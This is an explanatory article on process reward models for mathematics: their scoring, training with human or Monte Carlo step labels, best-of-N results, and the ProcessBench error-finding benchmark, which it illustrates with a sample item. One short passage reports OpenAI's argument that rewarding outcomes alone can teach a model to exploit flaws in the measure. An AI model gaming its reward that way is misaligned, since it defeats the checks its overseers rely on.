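# Open-Weight Process Reward Models for Mathematics and the Benchmarks That Test Them

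## What a process reward model is and where the idea came from

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, most often to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score, and its training depends only on whether the final answer is right. Both score solutions written by a language model, called the policy model. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions or as rewards in further training of the policy model.

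DeepMind and OpenAI did the early work on PRMs but did not release their models. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese companies, university groups and open-source projects released many open-weight PRMs for mathematics, which anyone can download and run. Researchers also built benchmarks to test whether a PRM can find a wrong step.

### What each kind of model scores

Take a short problem. A baker makes 4 trays of 15 rolls, sells 24 rolls and packs the rest in bags of two. How many bags does the baker fill? The right answer is 18. Suppose the policy model writes:

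1. 4 × 15 = 60 rolls.
2. 60 − 24 = 46 rolls left.
3. 46 ÷ 2 = 23 bags.

Step 2 is wrong, because 36 rolls are left. A good ORM would give this solution one low score, perhaps 0.05, which wouldn't show where the error is. A good PRM would output something like 0.98 after step 1 and 0.04 after step 2. The score after step 3 depends on the labelling convention, because the division is correct but starts from a wrong number. DeepMind's researchers labelled a step correct only if every step so far was correct, so step 3 would count as wrong. OpenAI's labellers mostly stopped at the first error, so step 3 would have no label.

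The difference matters most when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from DeepMind's experiments. A man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The policy model worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. An ORM's training data would label this solution correct because the final answer is right, but a person labelling the steps would reject the second step.

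Outcome labels and step labels can differ more than the models trained on them do. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that the finding may not hold in other fields, because in mathematics wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

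### How a PRM computes a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, its layers produce a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that depends on all the text so far. An output layer normally turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a scalar PRM, developers replace that output layer with a small scoring head that turns the hidden state into a single number, and they read the number at the last token of each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a PRM of this kind from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its head has two linear layers, and a blank line in the solution marks the end of a step.

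Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step *t* as

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

Here *x* is the problem, *s*₁:ₜ is the solution up to and including step *t*, and *f* is the language model with its scoring head and adjustable weights θ. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each score depends only on the text up to that point, so the model can score every step in a single pass over the finished solution.

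Training needs a label *y* for each step, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$L_t = -y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all labelled steps. In the baker's problem, a score of 0.04 on the wrong second step gives a loss of −log 0.96, or about 0.04. A score of 0.90 on the same step would give a loss of −log 0.10, or about 2.3, so a confident mistake changes the weights much more. Tokens in the middle of a step add nothing to the loss. The sample code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) masks out every position except the step boundaries.

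Some PRMs use a language model's ordinary output layer instead of a scalar head. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict a label token after each step and used the probability of the "positive" token as the step's score. They trained their ORM to predict at every token whether the whole solution was right, but used only the prediction at the final token.

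### Choosing among sampled solutions

A policy model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can produce many different solutions to one problem. In best-of-N, the developer samples N solutions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Majority voting, written maj@N, takes the most common final answer among the N samples and needs no reward model. The measure pass@N is the share of problems on which at least one of the N samples is right. It is the upper limit on best-of-N's accuracy, because best-of-N can only choose from those samples.

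Suppose the policy model makes eight attempts at the baker's problem. Three reach the correct answer, 18, four reach 23 and one reaches 17. Majority voting returns 23 and fails. The problem counts as solved under pass@8. Best-of-8 succeeds only if the reward model gives its highest score to one of the three solutions that reach 18.

A reward model can have little room to improve on majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2%, while pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight, averaged 74.7%. Even a perfect reward model could therefore add only 8.5 points, and an imperfect one can easily do worse than majority voting.

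Developers can also combine the two methods by adding the scores of all samples that share a final answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. This gave Uesato and colleagues a gain of about one percentage point over choosing the single highest-scoring sample. Lightman and colleagues tried it and saw no noticeable gain.

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and a PRM outputs one per step. An aggregation rule turns the step scores into a solution score. The three common rules, which *Adaptive Rectification Sampling for Test-Time Compute Scaling* (2025) lists together, are the product of the step scores, their minimum, and the score of the last step alone. The choice can change the winner. These are invented scores for three solutions to one problem, with each rule's highest value in bold:

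| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.70, 0.90 | **0.60** | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.85, six times | 0.38 | **0.85** | 0.85 |
| C | 0.97, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.40 | **0.99** |

The product and the last score rank A above B, while the minimum ranks B above A. Solution B has no suspicious step, but its product is low because it has six steps and each score below 1 reduces the product. Solution C's second step is probably wrong, but the last-score rule doesn't count that step.

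Lightman and colleagues chose the product of the step scores because they wanted the probability that every step is correct, though they noted that it is slightly biased against long solutions. The choice made little difference in their results, with 78.2% of problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports instead that the last step's score worked best, and suggests that the kind of training label explains the disagreement.

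### The first comparison, at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter language model. Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the right answer. After cleaning, the dataset held 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

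The PRM hardly beat the ORM. Each chose from 96 solutions per problem, sampled from a policy model trained on worked solutions. The final answer was wrong in 14.8% of the ORM's choices and 14.1% of the PRM's. The researchers also measured how often a solution with a right final answer contained a wrong step, and found rates of 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. These rates changed by several points depending on whether one rater or both had to see the error. I would not rank the two models on a gap that small, and DeepMind did not rank them either.

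The difference was clearer when the researchers changed how they trained the policy model. They trained one model only on whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate worked solutions. With majority voting, their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The 2022 case for step-level feedback therefore rested almost entirely on sounder reasoning rather than more right answers.

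### PRM800K and OpenAI's result

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more human labels. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team started with 1,085,590 labels and removed quality-control items and steps that labelers could not finish.

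Labellers gave each step one of three labels: positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). In the paper's main text, the neutral label is for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is still valid. In the labelling instructions, however, it is for a correct, easily checked step that makes no progress towards the solution. The team counted neutral steps as correct when scoring, and counting them as incorrect changed the result by less than one point.

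For about 95% of the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step. This reduced the work per solution and simplified the comparison with outcome labels, because for a solution with a mistake, the step labels added only the mistake's location. The team mostly showed labelers solutions with wrong final answers that the current PRM rated highly, because each was certain to contain an error the PRM had missed. As a result, only 14.2% of the labeled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct.

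The team ran a best-of-N test on 500 MATH problems it had kept out of training, with up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) report that the PRM's selections solved 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's 72.4% and majority voting 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

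Those figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and did not overlap with PRM800K. For a fair comparison, the team trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every amount of data. This held even when the large PRM had corrected the outcome labels so that solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning no longer counted as correct. Such false positives therefore explain only part of the gap. This is good evidence that the location of an error is useful information, though a model supplied the labels.

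Lightman and colleagues think their result differs from DeepMind's because they used much more step supervision. PRM800K has roughly 80 times as many step labels as the 2022 dataset, and in their small-scale experiments a little step supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

They also argued that step supervision is safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas rewarding outcomes alone can teach a model to exploit flaws in the measure. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. Here the safer method scored higher, and the team hoped that this "negative alignment tax" would encourage other developers to adopt step supervision. Their experiments used the PRM only to select answers, not to train a policy model.

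### The cost of human labels

OpenAI published the labels but not the reward model. Few other groups could afford to collect a dataset of that size. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that the team recruited mathematics and physics PhD students for work that resembled a teaching assistant's job and paid a little more. To qualify, candidates had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Lightman called a million labels "really expensive" and said that the team got only one attempt at the full process with GPT-4. Labeling harder mathematics would require people with rarer skills.

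Step labelling also gets more expensive as solutions get longer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) calculates that for N questions, n sampled solutions per question and m steps per solution, step supervision takes on the order of N × n × m judgements. Outcome supervision takes N × n, or just N if each question has a single known answer, because a program can then grade every sample against the answer key. PRM800K has about 67 step labels per problem, while an ORM needs only one answer per problem, which MATH already supplies.

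In small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that showing labelers the most convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as showing them randomly chosen solutions. But people still had to read every step, and Zhang and colleagues say researchers turned to automatic labeling because of the "prohibitive cost" of this work.

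## Step labels from sampled continuations: Math-Shepherd, RLHFlow and Skywork

A computer can label the steps of a solution if it has the problem's correct answer. It gives a language model the solution up to some step, has the model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completions reach that answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train a PRM without human step labels. It defines a good step as one that has the potential to lead to the correct answer. By this definition, a wrong step can count as good if the model later corrects the mistake, and a correct step can count as bad if the model can't finish the argument.

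### How the labelling works

Researchers call the result a Monte Carlo label, after the general technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample a solution to a problem whose answer *a*\* is known, and split it into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. For each step *i*, give a language model (the "completer") the problem and steps 1 to *i*, and sample K continuations, each running to a final answer.
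3. Compare the K final answers, *a*₁ to *a*_K, with *a*\*.
4. Turn the number of matches into a label.

A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. A soft label is the fraction that reach it:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

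The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Either label can serve as the target *y* in the cross-entropy loss, which also works with fractional targets.

The baker's problem shows how both kinds of label can go wrong. A baker makes 4 trays of 15 rolls, sells 24 and bags the rest in twos, so the answer is 18 bags. The two attempts below use invented counts for K = 8. The last step of each attempt needs no continuations because it already contains a final answer.

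| Step | Really correct? | Continuations reaching 18 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. 4 × 15 = 60 rolls | Yes | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| A2. 60 − 24 = 46 rolls left | **No** | 2 of 8 | **1** | 0.25 |
| A3. 46 ÷ 2 = 23 bags | No | (final answer 23) | 0 | 0 |
| B1. 24 rolls are 1.6 trays, so 2.4 trays are left | **Yes** | 0 of 8 | **0** | **0** |
| B2. 2.4 × 15 = 36 rolls left | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
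| B3. 36 ÷ 2 = 18 bags | Yes | (final answer 18) | 1 | 1 |

Step A2 is wrong, but two of the eight continuations redo the subtraction and get 36, so the hard label is 1. As a result, the first 0 in attempt A comes one step too late. Step B1 is correct but awkward, and all eight continuations round 2.4 trays down to 2 and answer 15 bags, so both labels are 0. Attempt B goes on to reach 18, but the formulas count only the sampled continuations. The soft label is less wrong than the hard label at A2, but just as wrong at B1.

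A larger K reduces one fault but worsens the other. If each continuation has probability *p* of reaching the right answer, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For *p* = 0.1, that is 34% with K = 4, 57% with K = 8 and 81% with K = 16. This increase makes the label more accurate for a correct step that the completer rarely finishes correctly, but less accurate for a wrong step that it occasionally repairs.

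### What the sampling costs

The number of continuations is the product of problems, solutions per problem, steps per solution and K. The settings in RLHFlow's *RLHF-Reward-Modeling*, the code repository of an open-source project, allow a realistic estimate. RLHFlow used about 15,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH, 15 solutions per problem and K = 16. For the number of steps, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, counted an average of five to seven in model-written solutions to problems from those two datasets. With six steps, five of which need continuations, the total is

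$$15{,}000 \times 15 \times 5 \times 16 = 18 \text{ million continuations.}$$

The labelling uses 80 continuations for every solution. A continuation is about half as long as a solution on average, so the labelling generates roughly 40 times as much text as writing the solutions did. An ORM doesn't need this extra text. The process produces about 1.35 million step labels, more than the 800,000 in PRM800K. Wang and colleagues list the computing cost as a limitation of their method but judge it well below the cost of human labels.

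The method also needs an answer key, so people still have to supply problems whose answers a program can check. It does not cover proofs or open-ended questions.

### OmegaPRM's search for the first error

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a Google method that uses binary search to find the first error in a solution, which takes less computation than testing every step. OpenAI's labellers also mostly stopped at the first error.

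The search starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and cuts it in the middle. The completer samples *k* continuations from the cut. If at least one reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and looks for the error in the second half; otherwise, it looks in the first half. It then halves the remaining part and repeats until one step is left. For a solution with M steps, this takes on the order of *k* log M continuations instead of *k*M. Google's team divided solutions into about 16 pieces and used *k* = 8, so a search takes about 4 × 8 = 32 continuations instead of the 128 needed to test every piece.

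A single misleading test sends the search the wrong way. In attempt A above, a cut after the wrong second step gives two successes out of eight, so the search would continue past it and place the error at the third step. A correct step like B1, from which every continuation fails, would make the search look for an error too early. To limit both errors, Luo and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 12,000 MATH questions and dropped every question that the model always or never got right. The model can recover from almost any wrong step if a question is too easy, and can fail after a perfect start if it is too hard.

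Binary search accounts for a fourfold saving. OmegaPRM saves more by keeping its continuations, because a continuation that ends in a wrong answer is itself a flawed solution with a first error to find. The stored partial solutions form a tree, and the algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, to decide where to look next. It scores a continuation *r* from a partial solution *s* as

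$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

where MC(*s*) is the soft label of the partial solution and len(*r*) is the continuation's length in tokens. The team set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. Take two wrong continuations of 500 tokens each. One that starts from a partial solution with a soft label of 0.75 scores 0.76, and one that starts from a soft label of 0.25 scores 0.54. The algorithm favours the 0.75 case because the model usually succeeds from that point, which makes the mistake avoidable and more instructive. The idea comes from OpenAI's practice of giving labellers convincing wrong answers. A further term in the selection rule favours partial solutions that the search has seldom visited.

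With the same computing budget, the team obtained 200,000 training examples by testing every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, 75 times as many. The larger set probably contains less than 75 times as much information, because many examples from one tree share their opening steps. The team trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM examples.

The paper's best-known result is a rise from 51% to 69.4% for Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems. Most of that rise came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a majority vote, which reached 67.2% without the PRM. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. For the open-weight Gemma 2 27B, the same weighting raised accuracy from 54.7% to 58.2%. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K reached 67.6% and 57.2% in the same two tests, so the automatic labels did slightly better. Another group, ModalMinds, has since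 reproduced the search in *MM-PRM*, an open implementation that extends it to problems with images.

### Math-Shepherd

Math-Shepherd appeared in December 2023. Its team came from Peking University, DeepSeek, the University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University and Ohio State University. The lead author, Peiyi Wang, worked on it as an intern at DeepSeek.

To build its training set, Math-Shepherd trained language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each, and removed duplicates. LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, then wrote eight continuations from each step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd used hard labels because it could represent them with two special tokens, "has potential" and "no potential", and train with an unmodified language-model training program.

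The team checked label quality by hand on 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and K = 4, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time, compared with about 75% for older automatic methods that compared each step with a reference solution. Accuracy fell when K rose above 4, which the team attributes to false positives, as the formula above would predict. The 86% is a narrow basis for trusting the whole dataset because it comes from a much larger completer than the one that labelled the training data, and from grade-school problems, while most of the training solutions answer harder ones. A year later, Zheng and colleagues suspected that such labels become unreliable on harder problems, where more of the right answers come from solutions with flawed steps.

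For the main test, the team sampled 256 solutions per problem from three policy models and scored each solution by its lowest step score. These are the percentages of problems solved on GSM8K and on the 500-problem MATH subset that OpenAI had used:

| Policy model | Test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | **93.2** | 92.4 |
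| | MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | **45.2** |
| LLemma 34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | **90.9** | 89.7 |
| | MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | **47.3** |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | **93.3** | 92.5 |
| | MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | **48.1** |

The PRM beat the ORM in every row. It led by about one point on GSM8K, where DeepMind had also found little difference, and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. A 1.7-point lead is only eight or nine of the 500 problems, so most of the evidence for the PRM's advantage comes from the Llama 2 result. Weighted voting improved results on MATH but worsened them on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a reward model is already strong enough for the task, voting only dilutes its scores.

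Their automatic labels also produced a better PRM for MATH than PRM800K's human labels did. The team attributes this to differences in the size and source of the data. By its count, the automatic dataset was four times larger, and its solutions came from models similar to those in the test, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

The reward model's size also mattered. As the number of samples grew, accuracy kept rising with a 70-billion-parameter reward model but started to fall with a 7-billion-parameter one. A small reward model scoring a large policy model's solutions did worse than majority voting. Most people who tried Math-Shepherd used a small reward model. On 3 January 2024, Wang released a version built on Mistral-7B on Hugging Face as *peiyi9979/math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm*. Its documentation includes a four-step solution to a problem about selling eggs. The model scores the last step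 0.996 when it correctly works out 9 × $2 as $18, and 0.024 when it gives $17. The first three scores are the same in both cases.

The paper also reports gains from using the PRM as a reward in training. All its accuracy figures are now out of date. In 2023, choosing among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model gave 48.1% accuracy on the MATH subset. By November 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 75.2% of MATH in a single attempt.

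### RLHFlow's two models

RLHFlow set out to reproduce Math-Shepherd with newer models and to publish everything needed to repeat the work. In November 2024 it released two PRMs, both trained from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same recipe. One was trained on 273,000 solutions generated by a Mistral-7B model that RLHFlow had trained on mathematics, and the other on 253,000 generated by DeepSeek's deepseek-math-7b-instruct. The stated settings would give at most about 225,000 solutions each, so some part of the description must be wrong. The PRMs' similar names cause some confusion, and RLHFlow adds to it by describing the DeepSeek version as trained on "Mistral-generated data" in the first line of its documentation, just before the link to the DeepSeek dataset.

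RLHFlow formats each solution as a chat in which each step is a user message and the PRM replies with a plus or a minus sign. The probability of the plus sign is the step's score, and the solution's score is the average of its step scores. Averaging penalizes a single bad step less than taking the product or the minimum does, because high scores on other steps can offset a low one.

RLHFlow tested both models by choosing among 1,024 solutions per problem:

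| Solutions from | Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Majority voting | 84.2 | 36.8 |
| | ORM, Mistral data | 90.1 | 43.6 |
| | PRM, Mistral data | **92.4** | **46.3** |
| DeepSeek-7B | Majority voting | 89.7 | 57.4 |
| | ORM, DeepSeek data | **93.4** | 52.4 |
| | PRM, DeepSeek data | 93.0 | **58.1** |
| | PRM, Mistral data | 91.9 | 56.9 |

With the weaker Mistral policy model, the PRM beat majority voting on MATH by 9.5 points. With DeepSeek's stronger model, it led by 0.7 points, or trailed by 0.5 if it was trained on Mistral's solutions. The ORMs did worse still on DeepSeek's MATH solutions, which supports using step labels over outcome labels, but the case for using a PRM instead of a simple vote looks much weaker.

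*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), an independent comparison of the same models on MATH, reports average accuracies of 49.1% for each RLHFlow model and 45.6% for Math-Shepherd's 7B release across three policy models and three sample sizes. Which RLHFlow model did better depended on the policy model. With 64 samples from a weak Mistral model, the PRM trained on Mistral data reached 30.2% and the one trained on DeepSeek data 25.2%. With 64 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the PRM trained on DeepSeek data was ahead, at 55.8% to 50.6%. More samples did not always help, as Math-Shepherd's accuracy on solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 66.4% with 4 samples to 65.6% with 64.

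RLHFlow kept Math-Shepherd's hard labels, and the evidence on that choice is mixed. Luo and colleagues found that training on soft labels gave clearly better accuracy at classifying individual steps, 70.1% against 63.3% for hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference when choosing among solutions. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), which uses the same kinds of generators and size of reward model as RLHFlow, reports strong best-of-N results with hard labels and suggests that rounding to 0 or 1 removes some of the sampling noise. These findings could all hold, because classifying steps and choosing among solutions are different tests.

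### Skywork

In November 2024 the Chinese company Kunlun released two PRMs through its Skywork team, as part of a series meant to imitate the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1. The Skywork-o1-Open-PRM models have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and were trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. Kunlun's documentation covers the base models, the test results and how to run the PRMs, but it doesn't disclose the training recipe, including where the solutions and step labels came from. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Skywork used Monte Carlo labels.

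Skywork tested its models on seven mathematics benchmarks, choosing among 64 solutions by the average step score. The average accuracies were:

| Solutions from | Majority voting | RLHFlow PRM (DeepSeek data) | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 72B ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-8B | 62.9 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 67.3 | **68.6** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.7 | 61.6 | **63.4** |
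| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 38.0 | 48.2 | 50.2 | **56.5** |

Skywork's 7B model beat majority voting by 1.4 to 5.1 points with all three policy models, and even its 1.5B model did slightly better than majority voting. RLHFlow's model did worse than majority voting with all three. The strongest reward model in the comparison was an ORM, but it has about ten times as many parameters as Skywork's 7B PRM. The averages are also less precise than they look because they give equal weight to AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one problem there moves the average by about half a point.

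Skywork's stronger base models are an obvious explanation for its lead over RLHFlow, but without the recipe we can't separate their effect from that of the labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, which is a different task from picking answers. On this benchmark, the Math-Shepherd, RLHFlow and Skywork models averaged between 26.6 and 42.1 out of 100, while a PRM that Alibaba trained on human labels averaged 56.5.

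### Releases up to early 2025

Other developers mixed label sources or moved away from pure Monte Carlo labels. According to OpenR's *Supervised Training for PRMs*, the project combined human labels from PRM800K, Math-Shepherd's data and its own dataset. Alibaba's Qwen team trained one PRM on PRM800K alone, then two more on filtered automatic labels. EurusPRM builds on a method that derives step scores from outcome labels.

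RLHFlow made its data, code, training settings and weights public, doing more than any other developer in the table to let others reproduce its work. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Date | Model | Developer | Base model | Label source | Licence | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | Math-Shepherd PRM 7B | Peking University, DeepSeek and others | Mistral-7B | Monte Carlo, hard labels | None stated with weights | Weights, data |
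| By Nov 2024 | Math-psa 7B | OpenR | – | PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and own data | – | Weights |
| Nov 2024 | Llama3.1-8B-PRM (Mistral and DeepSeek versions) | RLHFlow | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Monte Carlo, hard labels, K = 16 | Apache 2.0 for code | Weights, data, code |
| Nov 2024 | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 1.5B and 7B | Kunlun | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 1.5B and 7B | **Not disclosed** | Skywork Community License, commercial use allowed | Weights, code for running the model |
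| Dec 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Human labels (PRM800K) | – | Weights |
| Jan 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B and 72B | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B and 72B | Monte Carlo labels filtered by an LLM judge | – | Weights |
| Early 2025 | EurusPRM, Stages 1 and 2 | PRIME project | – | Outcome labels in Stage 1 | – | Weights |

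## ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step

In the best-of-N tests of Math-Shepherd, RLHFlow and Skywork, a PRM gets credit whenever the solution it picks ends in the right answer, so the tests don't show whether it detected any errors. The results also depend heavily on which policy model wrote the solutions. On 9 December 2024, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team released ProcessBench, which tests error-finding directly. It contains 3,400 solutions written by language models, and human experts marked the first error in each or confirmed that there was none.

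Before ProcessBench, researchers had few good test sets for finding the first wrong step in a solution. By the ProcessBench team's count, PRM800K's test data contains only 90 usable complete solutions, because the later part of that data cuts every solution off at its first error. MathCheck-GSM has 516 cases, but its faulty solutions were generated artificially from grade-school problems.

### The task

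A model receives a problem and a solution with *n* steps, *s*₀ to *s*ₙ₋₁. It must return one number:

$$i \in \{-1, 0, 1, \dots, n-1\}$$

The value −1 means every step is correct. Any other value is the position of the earliest error, counting from 0. The model gets credit only for an exact match with the experts' label, so a prediction that is one step off counts the same as missing the error.

ProcessBench counts only the first error because people can reasonably disagree about the steps after it. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce wrong values. The baker's third step, 46 ÷ 2 = 23, is an example. DeepMind and OpenAI treated such steps differently, but both would put the first error at the preceding subtraction, which is position 1 in ProcessBench's numbering.

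The experts counted a step as wrong if it contained a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misused concept. They also counted a missing condition or justification if it affected the solution's validity. They could use their own judgement on anything else, and they did not record the type of error.

Monte Carlo labels follow a different standard. In the baker's problem, the wrong subtraction got a hard label of correct because some continuations corrected the error. A PRM that predicted such labels perfectly would return 2 instead of 1 and get no credit.

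### An example from the benchmark

One test case asks for the integer *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, began its solution like this:

- **Step 0:** Cosine repeats every 360°.
- **Step 1:** 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- **Step 2:** Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- **Step 3:** Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

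The experts' label is 2. Steps 0 and 1 are right, but the identity in step 2 is false, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. For example, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The correct symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives *n* = 152. Step 3 is true as a statement about cosine, but it carries the error forward and leads to *n* = 28. A model gets no credit if it marks a later step as the first error.

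Zheng and colleagues also include a critique of this solution from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that the Qwen team had recently released. QwQ judged the first two steps correct but was unsure of the third. It then tried θ = 30°, found that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and returned 2, the index of the third step when counting from 0. A PRM with a scoring head can't write out a trial calculation like this.

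### How the team built the test set

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two harder public datasets with problems up to Olympiad level, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. The team left four of the less accurate models out of the two Olympiad-level subsets, and a coding bug kept two others out of the MATH subset.

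Some language models put a line break after every equation in their solutions, and others run several steps together in one paragraph. Since the answer in ProcessBench is a step number, the team wanted steps of a similar size. It removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model altered the wording of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team removed any solution whose final answer changed.

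Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also checked the final answers against the reference answers, so the team could include equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three subsets.

The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated over Olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, which slowed the work and made the labels less reliable. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions but told them to still check every step of the model's solution.

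Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts, one at a time, until three agreed on a label. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation. In fewer than 1% of solutions, the experts found no wrong step but the final answer was wrong, and the team removed those too.

Experts agreed less often on harder problems, and much less often when a solution contained an error:

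| Subset | Cases | Cases with an error | First three experts agreed, no error | First three experts agreed, error | Five experts needed, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 207 | 95.9% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 594 | 91.9% | 59.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 661 | 85.0% | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 759 | 80.1% | 47.8% | 26.6% |

About 200 of the 759 Omni-MATH cases with an error needed five experts, two of whom disagreed with the final label. The table also leaves out the discarded solutions. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the cases the team kept, or roughly 46% of everything they labelled.

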